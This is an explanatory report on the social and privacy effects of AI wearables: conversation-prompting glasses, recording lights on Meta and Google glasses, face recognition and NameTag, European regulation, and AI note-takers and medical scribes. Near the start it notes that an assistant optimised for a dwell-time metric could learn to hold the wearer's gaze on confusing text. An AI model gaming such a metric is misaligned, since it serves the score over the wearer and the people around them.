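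The assistant also learns from a questionable measure of usefulness, which is the time the wearer spent looking at a suggestion divided by the time needed to read it. A suggestion that the wearer stares at because it makes no sense would score higher than one understood at a glance. An assistant trained to raise this score could learn to keep the wearer looking at the text instead of at the other people.

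Wearers liked having something to say about unfamiliar topics, and one was sure that his group would have got stuck without the assistant. One wearer complained that the text changed too often, while another worried when none appeared. A third found it tiring to turn the suggestions into her own words and would have preferred a plain list of topics. The assistant was supposed to offer nothing when nobody needed help, but it offered help about nine times out of ten.

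Most of the other group members said they could barely tell when the wearer had help. But some described a wearer as "artificial while transitioning topics", "giving a speech" or "less genuine". In one group, the others remembered the wearer suddenly announcing that the Bahamas was sunny and nice while someone was talking about places like Cuba. The suggestion was apparently meant to bring the conversation back to its topic, which is odd among friends, though sensible in a meeting.

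A similar problem had come up in an early Wizard-of-Oz test, where a researcher supplied the prompts. One group member said that a man who was usually rather quiet had joined in more, but had also interrupted when the others were just chatting. Another wearer felt pressured to respond to the prompts, even though she knew they were only suggestions.

All the wearers in the main study had a bulky headset that can hide the eyes and upper face, so their partners could hardly have seen them reading. Partners might notice more, or mind less, if the wearer had ordinary-looking glasses. The study is much better evidence about how prompts affect the conversation than about how they affect eye contact.

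### What the partner cannot see

Like the woman in the café, the partner in these conversations can't tell what the wearer is reading, so she has less control as well as less information. She can't correct a false statement about herself or ask the wearer to ignore a true one, because she doesn't know what the lenses are showing him.

*Negotiating Dyadic Interactions through the Lens of Augmented Reality Glasses* (Chung, Fu and colleagues, 2023) shows this inequality clearly. In each of five pairs, one person wore glasses that could change how the other looked, for example by giving them an animal's face. Neuroscience News' *Smart Glasses, Dumb Etiquette* reported that the wearers generally became less anxious. Their partners, however, objected that they could not see the wearer's view and had lost control over how they appeared, and they worried that the glasses might be recording. Five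 pairs are too few to show how common such reactions are, and few people will alter a friend's face in everyday conversation. But a line of text describing the friend as bored could change how the wearer sees them just as much, and the friend would have even less reason to suspect it.

People seem to recognize the inequality when they imagine talking to someone who has the assistant. After trying *SocialMind*, over 95% of the 20 wearers said they would use such an assistant in live conversation, but only about 80% were willing to talk to someone else who was using one. That is a difference of about three people. All 20 had also just benefited from the assistant, so partners who had never worn the glasses might be less willing.

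Most of the evidence on prompts comes from wearers. The accuracy figures from Chen and colleagues and the satisfaction ratings for *SocialMind* describe how well the device served the wearer. In the group study, researchers also interviewed conversation partners, who supplied nearly all the evidence that prompted speech can sound false. If the researchers had interviewed only the wearers, they would have concluded that the main problems were the timing and length of the text.

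Partners in experiments also know that an assistant is present. In a café, a woman whose friend wears ordinary-looking glasses may not think of an assistant, just as readers of Alex's email didn't think of chatbots when nobody mentioned them. She might then enjoy the conversation more, because nothing would prompt her to listen for lines the assistant supplied, but she would also be drawing conclusions about him from words he did not choose.

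The difference is clearest when the glasses remember things for the wearer. *SocialMind* picks out personal details from earlier conversations, such as the partner's two dogs, and suggests bringing them up. When a man asks about a woman's dogs, she takes it as evidence that he listened last time and has thought of her since. If the glasses stored the detail, his question is only weak evidence of his attention, just as an apology from a chatbot is weak evidence of regret.

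### Captions, translation and memory

Captions raise fewer of these problems. They show a deaf or hard-of-hearing wearer what the partner said, and the wearer alone decides how to answer. Someone who reads captions on a phone has to keep looking away from the speaker's lips and expression, which many deaf people rely on, while glasses can put the words near the speaker's face.

For *Wearable Subtitles* (2020), Alex Olwal and colleagues at Google developed captioning glasses with help from 24 deaf and hard-of-hearing people. The prototype could run for up to 15 hours, because people who rely on captions to follow conversations need them throughout the day. Battery life still limits more ambitious systems such as *SocialMind*, which also tracks faces and posture and lasts about 70 minutes.

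Delay affects captions too. In a group, a deaf person who reads each sentence a second late may understand everything but find that someone else has already answered. If the captions don't name the speaker, she also has to look around the table to see who is talking. People who know she is using captions can help by pausing between turns and raising a hand before they speak. She therefore has good reason to tell them, and she loses nothing by doing so, unlike someone who gets his jokes from the glasses.

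Translation in glasses works similarly, with a further delay that faster computers can't remove. In German or Japanese the verb often comes at the end of the sentence, so an accurate translation has to wait for it. A pause of several seconds is still worthwhile for two people without a common language, who would otherwise usually have a much slower conversation or none. Text can also help when one person speaks the shared language less well. Some of *SocialMind*'s wearers read English better than they spoke it, and they used the suggestions to practise.

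The improvement in recall with the whispering assistant is the most encouraging result in this research for people with memory loss, although the 15 participants were between 20 and 40 and Chen and colleagues did not test anyone with a memory disorder. The same whispered name means something different when it comes from an old man's hearing device. His granddaughter knows that he has trouble remembering, so she is unlikely to take the name as proof of a good memory, but she can take it as a sign that he wanted to get it right.

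### Glasses instead of a phone

People often argue that smart glasses free attention, because a wearer can glance at a message without taking out a phone. Some research supports this. In the *ParaGlassMenu* experiment, the menu around the face did better than the phone. *Visual Behaviors and Mobile Information Acquisition* (2022) found that see-through displays suit people who have to divide their attention on the move, since they can watch their surroundings while they read. In a conversation, though, the wearer also has to follow what a friend is saying and respond at the right moments, and keeping her in view doesn't help with that.

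Chen and colleagues also tested GPT-4o on a web page, where participants had to look for help themselves and took 13.38 seconds to begin answering. Five of the participants also asked GPT-4o aloud and heard its short answers through the headset. They took 11.67 seconds, and participants said this disrupted the conversation more than the web page did, because everybody could hear them asking. Wearing the device on the head therefore saved very little time, and the whispering assistant was faster because participants didn't have to ask it for help.

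An assistant that offers help unprompted also creates new interruptions. In a hypothetical example, a man looks at his phone three times during dinner, for 20 seconds each time, so he is distracted for one minute. If his glasses instead show him 60 prompts and messages and he looks at each for two seconds, he is distracted for two minutes, although no single glance seems to matter. Glasses free up attention only if they reduce the total time people spend looking at devices, and researchers would have to follow people through ordinary meals and meetings for weeks to find out whether they do.

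Such a count would leave out one advantage of the phone, which is that his friend can see when he has stopped listening and wait until he puts it down. With glasses, she may keep talking without realizing that he is reading. A designer could restore some of that information, for example with a sign on the outside of the frame that shows whether he is reading captions or email. Until then, she depends on him to tell her or to take the glasses off.

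## Cameras and face recognition in glasses

Most of what a wearer's display shows concerns the person he is talking to, but the camera also affects people he never speaks to, such as a family at the next table or a passenger across the aisle of a train. They have not agreed to this, and they can only look at the outside of the glasses to judge whether he is filming them.

### Google Glass

Google sold the first pairs of Glass to selected testers in 2013 for $1,500 each. A small prism above the right eye served as a display, with a camera next to it. The wearer could take a photo or start a video by speaking a command or pressing a button on the frame, and later by winking. A video lasted ten seconds unless the wearer extended it, and continuous filming drained the battery in less than an hour.

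People still objected, because they could not tell when Glass was recording. The law firm Mills & Reeve noted in 2019 that Google said it had provided lights and sounds to alert people nearby. But the light was the glow of the display, which also came on when the wearer checked the time or read a message. Critics called the wearers "Glassholes", and in 2014 Google published advice asking them not to be "creepy or rude". Google had ruled out face-recognition apps in 2013.

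A Seattle bar, the 5 Point Cafe, announced a ban on Google Glass in March 2013, before most people could buy it. Casinos and cinemas followed. In January 2014, federal agents took a man out of a cinema in Columbus, Ohio, and questioned him on suspicion of pirating the film. His Glass held his prescription lenses, and he said he had switched it off. The agents found no recording of the film, but nobody sitting near him could have known whether he was recording.

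*In Situ with Bystanders of Augmented Reality Glasses* (2014), by Tamara Denning, Zakariya Dehlawi and Tadayoshi Kohno, reports interviews with 31 people who had been near someone wearing such a device, conducted over 12 sessions in cafés. Most were indifferent or negative. Those who thought the glasses differed from other cameras mentioned how subtle they were and how easily they could record. Whether recording seemed acceptable depended partly on what the person was doing. Participants were interested in having wearers ask permission and in devices that would block recording. The sample is small, but the answers suggest that people wanted to know about recording and have a say in it, and did not object to every camera.

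Google stopped selling Glass to the public in January 2015 and sold versions for workplaces from 2017 until March 2023. With so few people wearing smart glasses in public, the privacy problem seemed to have gone away. The European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS, 2019) saw no urgent need for laws specific to such devices.

### Seven million pairs

EssilorLuxottica, which makes Meta's Ray-Ban and Oakley glasses, reported selling more than seven million pairs of them in 2025, over three times as many as the year before. In *Think Twice Before Buying or Using Meta’s Ray-Bans*, an article for the digital-rights group Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), Klosowski (2026) wrote that such glasses had moved from niche to mainstream within a year.

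*Die Zukunft des Sehens?* (Schmidt, 2026) reports a survey by the German industry association Bitkom in which 43% of respondents were interested in wearing smart glasses and 15% had already used a pair. But 76% did not want other people to record them with smart glasses. Since 43% and 76% add up to 119%, at least 19% of respondents must have been interested in wearing the glasses but not wanted others to record them with a pair.

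Google Glass was easy to recognize, so people could easily avoid its wearers or throw them out. Current smart glasses look like ordinary ones. Ray-Ban Meta's best-known model resembles the Wayfarer, a design from the 1950s, but contains a 12-megapixel camera, five microphones and 32 gigabytes of storage (PPC Land, 2026). *EU Privacy Overhaul Could Let Meta Use Smart Glasses Footage* (Soares, 2026) cites a study by HateAid, a German organization that campaigns against digital violence, in which 65% of adults could not confidently tell smart glasses from ordinary ones.

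The AI assistant is the other large change. When a wearer asks it what building he is looking at, he sends it a picture that may include people on the pavement. He might keep no photo and feel that he has not photographed anyone, even though a company's servers process their faces.

### A raised phone and a small light

Someone who films openly with a phone usually holds it up, points it and keeps still for a moment, so others can notice the posture and turn away, object or smile. People can also film strangers secretly with a phone, as the Irish broadcaster RTÉ pointed out, but they have to hide that posture or pretend to be doing something else. Glasses remove the cue of a raised phone, because the wearer only has to look at someone, as people do all the time. Manufacturers have replaced that cue with a recording light.

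A small white light on the front of Meta's glasses flashes when the wearer takes a photo or video. A sensor is supposed to block the camera if something covers the light. Hamburg's data protection authority, which is responsible for Meta in Germany, tested how well this works and published its results in September 2026.

The investigators found that the light was hardly visible outdoors or in sunshine. *Datenschutzbehörde sieht bei Meta Smart Glasses Risiko für heimliche Aufnahmen* (Nicolaus, 2026) reports that only people close to the wearer and looking almost straight at the glasses could regularly tell that the glasses were recording. During a video, the light on first-generation glasses alternates between dim and bright, while the light on the second generation alternates between off and bright, which is somewhat easier to see. When a wearer asks the assistant about the surroundings,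 the older light only glows dimly and the newer one stays off, even though the camera has just taken a picture. The investigators also found more than one way for a wearer to defeat the sensor.

Nicolaus criticized the report for not stating the distances and angles from which the investigators judged whether the light was visible. Without them, nobody can repeat the test exactly or work out how close someone must be to see the light. The finding about the assistant doesn't depend on distance or angle, because in that case the light stayed off.

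Even a visible light only helps people who notice it. In *Somebody's Watching Me?* (2015), Rebecca Portnoff and colleagues tested the similar light beside a laptop's webcam. Only 45% of participants noticed it come on while they worked at the computer, and only 5% did while they worked on paper in front of it. These participants were indoors with the light directly in front of them at a fixed distance, whereas a bystander in a street has to spot a similar light on a stranger's moving head.

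Those who do notice it may not know what it means. In HateAid's study, 61% of adults did not correctly recognize the light on the glasses as a recording signal. HateAid wants Germany to ban sales of one Ray-Ban model, so it would be useful for a group with no stake in the matter to repeat the survey. If half of all bystanders noticed the light, to use an invented figure, and 39% of those understood it, only about one in five would know that the wearer was filming:

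*0.50 × 0.39 ≈ 0.20*

A flashing light is therefore good evidence that the camera is on, but the absence of one is poor evidence that it is off.

In Germany, the legality of the glasses may depend on this light. German law bans devices that pass for everyday objects and serve to record people secretly. Two weeks before the Hamburg results came out, *Debatte um Smart Glasses* (Nicolaus, 2026) reported that the Federal Network Agency, which enforces the ban, saw no grounds for applying it because people can tell from the light when the glasses are recording. Hamburg's authority disagrees. HateAid has filed a criminal complaint against managers at Meta, Ray-Ban, Oakley and four retailers.

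### From a face to a name

A recording shows what a stranger looks like and what she was doing, and face recognition can add who she is. The software first finds a face in the picture. This step, called face detection, does not identify anyone, and cameras have long used it for focusing. The software then cuts out the face, and a neural network converts it into a template, a list of usually a few hundred numbers. Developers train the network on many photos of the same people until it produces similar lists for photos of one person and dissimilar lists for photos of different people.

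To find a name, the software compares the new template with stored ones that already have names attached. One common measure of similarity multiplies the two lists number by number and adds up the results. Suppose, for illustration, that templates had only two numbers, and that Anna's stored template was (0.6, 0.8). A face in the street produces (0.8, 0.6), and another produces (1, 0):

*first face: 0.6 × 0.8 + 0.8 × 0.6 = 0.96*

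*second face: 0.6 × 1 + 0.8 × 0 = 0.60*

If the software accepts any score above 0.9 as a match, it will display "Anna" for the first face and nothing for the second. The first face might still belong to Anna's sister. A developer could raise the threshold to 0.97 to avoid that mistake, but then the software would more often fail to recognize Anna in bad light or with a new haircut.

The template contains no name, so the people the software can identify depend on what it compares the template with. This could be a list of 30 friends, everyone in the wearer's social network or every photo that a search engine can find.

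### How often the name would be wrong

The false-match rate is the chance that the templates of two different people will count as a match. Even a very low rate can produce many wrong names, because the software compares every face the wearer meets with every person on the list. Suppose a man sees 200 faces a day and his glasses store 1,000 people. All the figures here are invented to show how the numbers combine:

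*false matches a day = faces seen × people stored × false-match rate*

| People stored | False-match rate | False matches a day |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1,000 | 1 in 10,000 | 20 |
| 1,000 | 1 in 1,000,000 | 0.2 (one every five days) |
| 50 | 1 in 1,000,000 | 0.01 (one every 100 days) |
| 1,000,000 | 1 in 1,000,000 | 200 |

If a wearer sees 200 people a day and the glasses compare each face with a list of 1,000 people, a system that is wrong in one comparison in 10,000 would show about 20 wrong names a day. If 10 of the 200 people were on the list and the software recognized them all, it would show 10 right names and 19 wrong ones, so only about a third of the names would be right. At an error rate of one in a million, 98% would be right. With a million people on the list, however, even that lower rate would produce as many false matches as faces.

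Some people are misidentified more often than others, which the calculation ignores. Relatives and lookalikes are matched with each other more often than strangers are. In 2019 the US National Institute of Standards and Technology reported that many algorithms produced false matches 10 to 100 times more often for Asian and African American faces than for white ones. Algorithms have improved a great deal since, but an average error rate still doesn't show who is misidentified most often. The man in the example might find his glasses nearly faultless because most of the people around him belong to the group the software identifies most accurately.

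Better accuracy would not answer the main objection to face recognition in glasses, which is that it can identify people who need to avoid being found. Errors do cause problems. The wearer might greet a stranger by the wrong name, which is a nuisance, or see a false warning about the person's past, which is dangerous. But a woman who has moved to get away from a violent former partner has more to fear from a system that always identifies her correctly.

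### The Harvard demonstration and NameTag

In 2024, two Harvard students, AnhPhu Nguyen and Caine Ardayfio, showed that ordinary commercial glasses could be used to identify strangers. They connected the camera on a pair of Meta's glasses to an existing face search service, a language model and public records. The system could find a stranger's name, and sometimes a home address or phone number, while the wearer was still nearby. In their video, one of the students greeted a woman on public transport as if they had met through an organization she was involved in, and she seemed to believe him. The students said they wanted to make people aware of the risk, and they did not release their code.

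The same system would have worked with a phone, but the student would have had to hold it up in front of the woman's face before greeting her. Her mistake was reasonable, because a man who knows someone's name and where she volunteers has usually met her.

Meta was working on its own face recognition. According to WIRED's *Meta Silently Added Face-Recognition Code for Its Smart Glasses* (June 4, 2026), the company had added the code to its AI app in several updates that year, while saying publicly that it was still "thinking through" such a feature. The feature, called NameTag internally, was designed to identify people in the camera's view and alert the wearer when it recognized someone. Customers' phones already contained three AI models for detecting faces, cropping them and encoding them as biometric data, according to passages of WIRED's analysis quoted in Pixel Envy's *Not-Yet-Enabled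 Code Added to Meta A.I. App*. Outside experts reproduced the analysis.

Meta had not switched NameTag on for users, but PPC Land reported that the EFF and WIRED found someone could trigger the software manually to identify people the glasses had encountered before. NameTag also stored unrecognized faces on the wearer's phone, according to The Next Web's *Meta pulled facial recognition code from its smart glasses app*. This storage matters more to bystanders than any other part of the design, because a wearer could have collected face templates of strangers without choosing to.

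Meta removed the code one day after the report, according to WIRED, which examined the new version of the app. The app was on more than 50 million phones. *One day after discovery, Meta pulls facial recognition code* (Ars Technica, 2026) reported that Andy Stone, Meta's vice president of communications, told WIRED the feature was purely exploratory. Meta also denied that the timing of the removal was related to WIRED's story and said it had made no decision about face recognition.

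Companies sometimes ship unfinished code that they never activate, so the discovery does not prove that Meta would have launched NameTag. More than 70 advocacy groups had asked Meta in April to scrap the feature, warning that stalkers and abusers could use it, according to a WIRED passage reproduced by EPIC (2026), one of those groups. Hamburg's investigators independently found database tables in the app with names such as "face_group", but the tables were empty and the investigators found no sign that recognition was running. A bystander could not have learned any of this by looking at the glasses, and could not tell if a later update brought the feature back.

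### Recognition for people who cannot see faces

The strongest argument for face recognition in glasses is that it could help people who cannot recognize others by sight. A sighted person can spot a colleague down a corridor and decide whether to greet or avoid them, but a blind person has to wait until the colleague speaks. With face recognition, a blind person could learn who has joined a meeting or sat down beside them. It could also help people with prosopagnosia, who can see faces but have trouble recognizing them.

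Blind wearers already benefit considerably from glasses that only describe things. Karina Henseleit, who was born blind and advises disabled people on taking part in everyday life, has her glasses describe her reflection, including any stains on her clothes, according to *Wer erkannt wird* (2026), a German blog post about a podcast she appeared on. PPC Land reported that Meta has given 15,000 pairs to visually impaired adults in Ireland.

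A system that helps a blind wearer recognize her friends could be much narrower than one that names strangers. It could store the faces of 50 people who had agreed to it and ignore everyone else. With a false-match rate of one in a million, it would make a mistake about once in 100 days, and most of the people it named would be glad to help correct it. She would hear her friends' names and nothing about the strangers in the room, which is roughly what a sighted person learns by looking around.

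A version that recognized only friends who had consented would still have to turn each stranger's face into a template, if only for a fraction of a second, to check it against the list. The friends' consent doesn't cover that step. EU law generally prohibits using biometric data to identify people unless a specific exception applies, so even this version might be illegal there. Discarding every unmatched template immediately would remove most of the harm.

 

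However, bystanders would have to take that on trust, and NameTag stored the faces that such a system should discard. According to *Wer erkannt wird*, Meta had planned to offer recognition to blind people first and then to everyone. An exception for blind users would not protect strangers if it were later extended to everyone.

### What European regulators ask for

In October 2026 the European Data Protection Board (EDPB), which brings together the EU's national data protection authorities, set out its first position in the non-binding *Statement on Smart glasses* (2026). The EDPB was concerned that the glasses make recording nearly invisible and can pick up background conversations that don't involve the wearer. It also warned that people may behave less spontaneously merely because they think someone could be recording them. This harm could occur even if every camera in the room were off.

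Much of the statement deals with who is responsible. The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, does not apply to purely personal or household activities. A woman who films her father's birthday and sends the video to her sister is therefore exempt. If she posts it on a public account, she has to comply with the law, which includes telling people what she is doing with their data. The companies behind the glasses and their AI services have their own duties in either case, and the EDPB says they should not rely on wearers to inform bystanders for them.

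Hamburg's authority takes a stricter view of wearers. It compares someone who uses the assistant on public transport to the operator of a body-worn camera, and thinks the household exemption will often not apply. Valid consent would require the wearer to make it clear that he is recording, for example by saying so aloud or wearing a visible sign. If he has left AI training switched on, the authority considers the exemption lost altogether, because Meta then receives data about other people for its own purposes. Contextual integrity supports a similar conclusion, since passengers on a tram expect others to glance at them but not to add their faces to a training set. The authority would allow visually impaired wearers some leeway, case by case, partly because a cane or guide dog often makes them recognizable.

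These rights do little for a bystander who doesn't know she has been recorded. Kleanthi Sardeli, a lawyer at the privacy group noyb, told Soares that people would first have to learn of the recording and then walk up to the wearer and ask him to delete it. The EDPB's most useful demand is therefore for signals that people can't easily miss. Its chair, Anu Talus, suggested bright lights, sounds, smartphone notifications or distinctive designs, according to a press release carried by Europrivacy (2026). People would notice a distinctive design even in sunshine and with the camera off, as they did with Glass, but the new glasses have sold largely because they look like ordinary ones. Notifications would reach only bystanders who carry a phone and look at it.

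EU governments are backing changes to the GDPR that could make it easier to train AI on such recordings. Soares reported that their version would drop an unconditional right to object that the European Commission had proposed, so a company could sometimes continue the training despite an objection. The Dutch data protection authority, by contrast, examined six models and advised consumers in November not to buy camera glasses for general use for now. A week later, Dutch groups asked an Amsterdam court to halt sales of Meta's glasses. A ruling is expected by December 24.

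### Google's second attempt

Google announced its own safeguards in November, before its new glasses go on sale on December 10, starting at $395 (Stinson, 2026, *Google's Smart Glasses Could Fix A Major Privacy Issue For The Public*). Bystanders had told the company that they worried most about being filmed without their knowledge, and that a sign that the glasses were recording would help most.

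*Google smart glasses privacy features cover wearers and the people around them* (Pogorelec, 2026) describes a light that comes on when the wearer takes a photo or video. Sensors should block the camera if anyone covers or tampers with the light. When the wearer asks Google's assistant, Gemini, about a scene, the glasses should redact bystanders' faces before Gemini processes the image. Google says it won't use these images for AI training or advertising. It also bans apps in its store from changing how the light behaves and from using the camera to live-stream on social media or identify faces in real time.

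Redaction is probably the most valuable of these measures for a bystander, because it works without her having to notice anything. It deals with the case in which Meta's newer light stays off. But it applies to questions put to Gemini, not to an ordinary video that the wearer saves and later uploads to a face search service. Blocking the camera stops a wearer from hiding the light, but a bystander may still miss a light that is working properly. Pogorelec also stressed that the tamper detection and redaction are design intentions, and advised testing them before allowing the glasses near sensitive material. Hamburg's results with Meta's sensor support this advice.

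Redaction also disadvantages blind wearers. If Gemini never receives a face, it presumably can't tell a blind woman whether the person in front of her is smiling, let alone who it is.

### Bans by venues

Courts in England and Wales banned Meta's glasses in August 2026 because the law restricts taking pictures in court. Visitors have to hand them in at the entrance and collect them on the way out, Eunews reported. Earlier that year, a judge rejected a witness's evidence after finding that someone had coached him through smart glasses connected to his phone, according to Doughty Street Chambers.

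Cinemas, schools, swimming pools and concert venues have also introduced restrictions, though not always to protect bystanders. British cinema operators cited both privacy and film piracy, and their rules vary by venue, according to Reuters' *UK cinemas restricting Meta AI and other smart glasses over piracy concerns* (2026). *Meta smart glasses* (Constantin, 2026) traces the cinema rule back to 2014 and Google Glass. *Ich sehe was, was du nicht siehst* (Köver and Reuter, 2026) mentions Potsdam's ban in its public pools, which relates more directly to the people in view.

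A ban means bystanders don't have to watch for a recording light, and it suits places where nobody should be filming anyway. But staff can enforce it only if they recognize the glasses, and most adults in HateAid's study could not do that with confidence. A court with security checks at the door can inspect every pair, but a lifeguard has to guess which glasses have cameras. Bans also don't protect people in the street or on a train unless a city extends them there, as Hamburg's parliament has proposed for public transport.

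They can also exclude people who have good reasons for wearing the glasses. Someone whose only prescription glasses have a camera needs a second pair to watch the film. Henseleit says she is no longer sure when to wear hers, and the journalist who interviewed her thinks that everyone who wears such glasses is now under suspicion. Venues could make exceptions for disabled wearers, but staff would then have to ask people about their disabilities at the door.

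## Devices that record and transcribe conversations

A pendant that records conversations is harder to notice than camera glasses because it has no lens. A cinema that turns away camera glasses will probably let in someone wearing one. Many people already encounter similar technology at work, where software transcribes their video calls. Both the pendants and the software turn remarks that everyone would have half forgotten by the next day into text that someone can search years later.

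### Pendants, earbuds and meeting bots

*The hottest AI wearables and gadgets you should know about* (Forristal, 2026) lists several recorders that people can wear all day. Bee costs $49.99, clips to clothing or straps to the wrist, and turns the wearer's conversations into notes and reminders. Omi, an $89 necklace, uses ChatGPT to turn conversations into summaries and to-do lists. Amazon, which bought Bee in 2025, now has two new models, as Henderson (2026) reported in *Two Bees or not two Bees, that is the question*. Other recorders look like everyday items, such as the tie clips and credit cards mentioned in *When AI Joins the Meeting* (2026), a guide for employers from the law firm Clifford Chance.

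These devices do not necessarily record all the time. Forristal wrote that Bee records everything it hears, but BGR's *Amazon's AI 'Bee' Gadget Sounds Like A Privacy Nightmare* points out that Bee is not always listening, and it has a mute button. It also has a green light, which people may easily miss on someone's wrist.

Meeting note-takers such as Otter often join a video call as an extra participant, so everyone can see them in the participant list. The host normally switches the tool on. Some products let only the host control it, while others let any participant pause it, according to Morrison Foerster's *Wiretapping Theories Reach AI Notetakers*. *The Call is Coming from Inside the AI as Wiretap Claims Multiply* (Bleicher and Landis, 2026) describes a lawsuit that alleges Granola instead captures sound from the user's own microphone and speakers, and that other people on the call get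 no notice unless the user turns one on.

In a July 2026 survey of 500 American workers, a third said an AI note-taker had been present in their meetings, the television station KEYT reported. Another 22.4% didn't know whether one had recorded them.

### From speech to search result

Suppose Ana tells her colleague Ben on a video call, "I might leave if they close the Denver office." Ben has a note-taker running.

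| Stage | What exists | Who can typically reach it |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Speech | Sound that is gone in a moment | Ben, and anyone within earshot |
| Audio file | Ana's voice, with her tone and hesitations | Ben and the company that runs the tool, unless it deletes the audio |
| Transcript | Her words, with her name and the time | Ben, anyone he shares it with, and the company and its contractors if its terms allow |
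| Summary | Perhaps "Ana plans to leave over Denver" | Everyone who gets the email, and anyone they forward it to |
| Search index | Numbers that represent what each passage means | Anyone with permission to search Ben's meetings |

To build the index, the software cuts the transcript into passages and converts each one into a list of numbers, much as face recognition converts a face. It converts a question the same way and retrieves the passages whose numbers are most similar. Someone who asks "Who is thinking of resigning?" can therefore find Ana's sentence, although she never used the word "resigning". A language model can also write an answer from the retrieved passages. *Black Mirror?* (Ma, Govers and colleagues, 2026) describes this arrangement in the Looki L1, a wearable camera that saves short clips of the wearer's day. Before such tools existed, hours of recordings were fairly private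 in practice because hardly anyone had time to listen to them.

Companies differ in what they keep and how they use it. Amazon says that Bee never stores audio and that only the customer can open the transcripts, unless the customer shares them. This protects the wearer, but the person talking to the wearer has no account from which to delete the transcript. Without the audio, nobody can check a disputed transcript. Other companies sell data from their note-taking tools or train AI on confidential transcripts, as Bussewitz (2026) reported in *AI notetakers promise easy meeting recaps, but some professionals question their use*.

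### What the record gets wrong

Researchers usually measure a transcript by its word error rate:

*word error rate = (words replaced + words left out + words added) / words spoken*

If the software drops "might" from Ana's nine-word sentence, the error rate is 1/9, or about 11%. Dropping "the" would give the same rate but do no harm. People speak at roughly 150 words a minute, so even a 2% rate would mean about 180 errors in an hour-long meeting, most of them trivial.

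Allison Koenecke and colleagues tested speech recognition from five large companies in 2020 and found average error rates of 35% for Black Americans and 19% for white Americans. In 2024, another team she led found that OpenAI's Whisper invented whole phrases or sentences in about 1% of recordings. Today's systems are better, but as with face recognition, the average error rate may hide differences between groups.

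Published error rates for summaries are harder to find, and a summary can be wrong even when the transcript is perfect. *Impact of Ambient Scribes on Primary Care Communication Pathways* (Huang, Jelich and colleagues, 2026) studied 17 family doctors around Toronto who used AI scribes, which draft medical notes from a recording of the visit. One patient mentioned heartburn in passing, and the scribe listed it as the main diagnosis. A man said that his wife's leg hurt too, and the scribe recorded her leg pain in his notes. Another patient's notes left out her metastatic cancer because she and her doctor both knew about it and had no need to mention it.

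All 17 doctors described transcription errors, though Huang and colleagues did not measure how often the errors occurred. The doctors used the scribes in 2024, so current ones may be more accurate. But a scribe that works only from sound can't detect where a patient is pointing when she says "it hurts here". Some doctors found plausible mistakes the hardest to deal with, because they could not tell whether a detail in the notes had never been said or they had missed it themselves. Doctors review the notes before filing them, but a meeting summary may go to everybody seconds after the call. If the summary left out Ana's "might", she would have to explain the error to her manager afterwards.

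### Remarks that reach the wrong people

Marathon Engineering, a New Jersey company, dismissed the scientist Lindsay Waninger in a remote meeting in February 2025. After she left the call, three colleagues kept talking while the note-taking tool Fireflies kept recording. It then gave her the transcript, according to Clifford Chance. One colleague had hoped her replacement would be "a relatively strapping young man". Waninger sued for sex discrimination in August 2026. Fortune's *AI notetakers are creating HR nightmares* (2026) describes similar cases in which an assistant recorded gossip about people who had left a call and emailed it to the whole team.

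Under contextual integrity, the transcript broke the norms of the conversation because the three colleagues were speaking only to one another. But if Waninger's allegations are true, it also gave her evidence of discrimination that she would otherwise never have seen. Many people hope a wearable recorder will give them similar evidence. Ma and colleagues analysed 5,053 social media comments about the Looki camera, and some of the English-language ones imagined using its recordings against partners or friends who deny what they said. "The amount of arguments I could win," one person wrote. Commenters writing in Chinese were more likely to imagine employers using such devices to control workers.

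The wearer of a recording device chooses which conversations to record and which parts to show, so he would not be a neutral witness. A friend who didn't record anything has only her memory with which to dispute his transcript.

Lawyers have particular reason to worry because sharing a confidential conversation with a third party can remove its legal protection. Bussewitz reported that in February 2026 a federal judge in New York ordered a criminal defendant to give prosecutors documents he had created for his lawyers, because he had shared them with Claude. *The Meeting Bot Nobody Invited Is Now Exhibit A* (PYMNTS, 2026) reports that corporate lawyers have begun removing AI note-takers before meetings start.

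### Do people hold back?

There is little direct evidence on whether AI transcription changes what people say. *AI-Mediated Employee Voice and Performance* (2026), a paper on how employees raise problems at work, treats the effect of AI listening as an open question. A good experiment would randomly assign an AI note-taker to some conversations and not others, then compare what people revealed, but researchers do not seem to have done this with current tools.

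Some of the best recent evidence comes from clinics. Seven of the 17 doctors in Huang and colleagues' study thought that some patients reconsidered what to disclose when an AI scribe was on, even after agreeing to it. One man asked his doctor to switch it off while they discussed a very sensitive matter, although the doctor had offered to delete the recording. The doctor thought the man didn't want "somebody else to formulate an opinion" on him. The researchers did not interview patients, so these are only the doctors' impressions.

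Scribes can also make it easier to talk. Ten of the doctors said they could listen more actively because they no longer had to type, and one reported that patients with mental health problems felt more heard. Patients might disclose more to a doctor who is less distracted, but the scribe's record might also discourage them, and nobody has measured which effect is larger.

The most detailed account of self-censorship is *I, Robot?* (2025), by a man who uses a communication aid to speak. He logged his conversations for seven months for research on personalizing such aids with AI. Within two weeks he was avoiding certain words and phrases. He compared this to not swearing in front of children, and noticed it even when chatting with a woman at a bar or talking late at night with a close friend. Because he was studying himself, he may have been more watchful than most people would be.

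Workplace studies have found mixed reactions to recording and analysing meetings. In *AutoMeet* (2025), most of the 41 people asked in automotive engineering said they would let software record their meetings to write the minutes, but they were told that the recording would be deleted after processing and used for nothing else. Four said that recording inhibits open discussion, and four said that it makes a permanent record of statements nobody meant to be final. *Recorded Business Meetings and AI Algorithmic Tools* (Cardon, Ma and Fleischmann, 2023), which drew on interviews with 50 American, Chinese and German employees, found that AI analysis of meetings could make people feel either safer or less safe about speaking.

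Read AI, which sells a note-taker, analysed 159,870 meetings and reported that women spoke 9% more than men, relative to their numbers, when AI was present. The Persistent's *When AI is Listening, Women Speak More* contrasts this with studies in which women spoke 25% less than men. But those studies covered different meetings, so the contrast can't show that the note-taker caused the difference. Speaking time also doesn't measure how frankly people spoke.

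People's reactions to being recorded probably depend on how they fear the recording could harm them. *Understanding Barriers and Facilitators for Ethnic Minority Groups to Audio Recording* describes workshops on recording discussions about joining clinical trials. South Asian women said they had held back concerns in a recorded mock discussion, and South Asian men worried that someone might hear part of what they said out of context. Most Chinese participants were comfortable with being recorded if they could have the recording afterwards.

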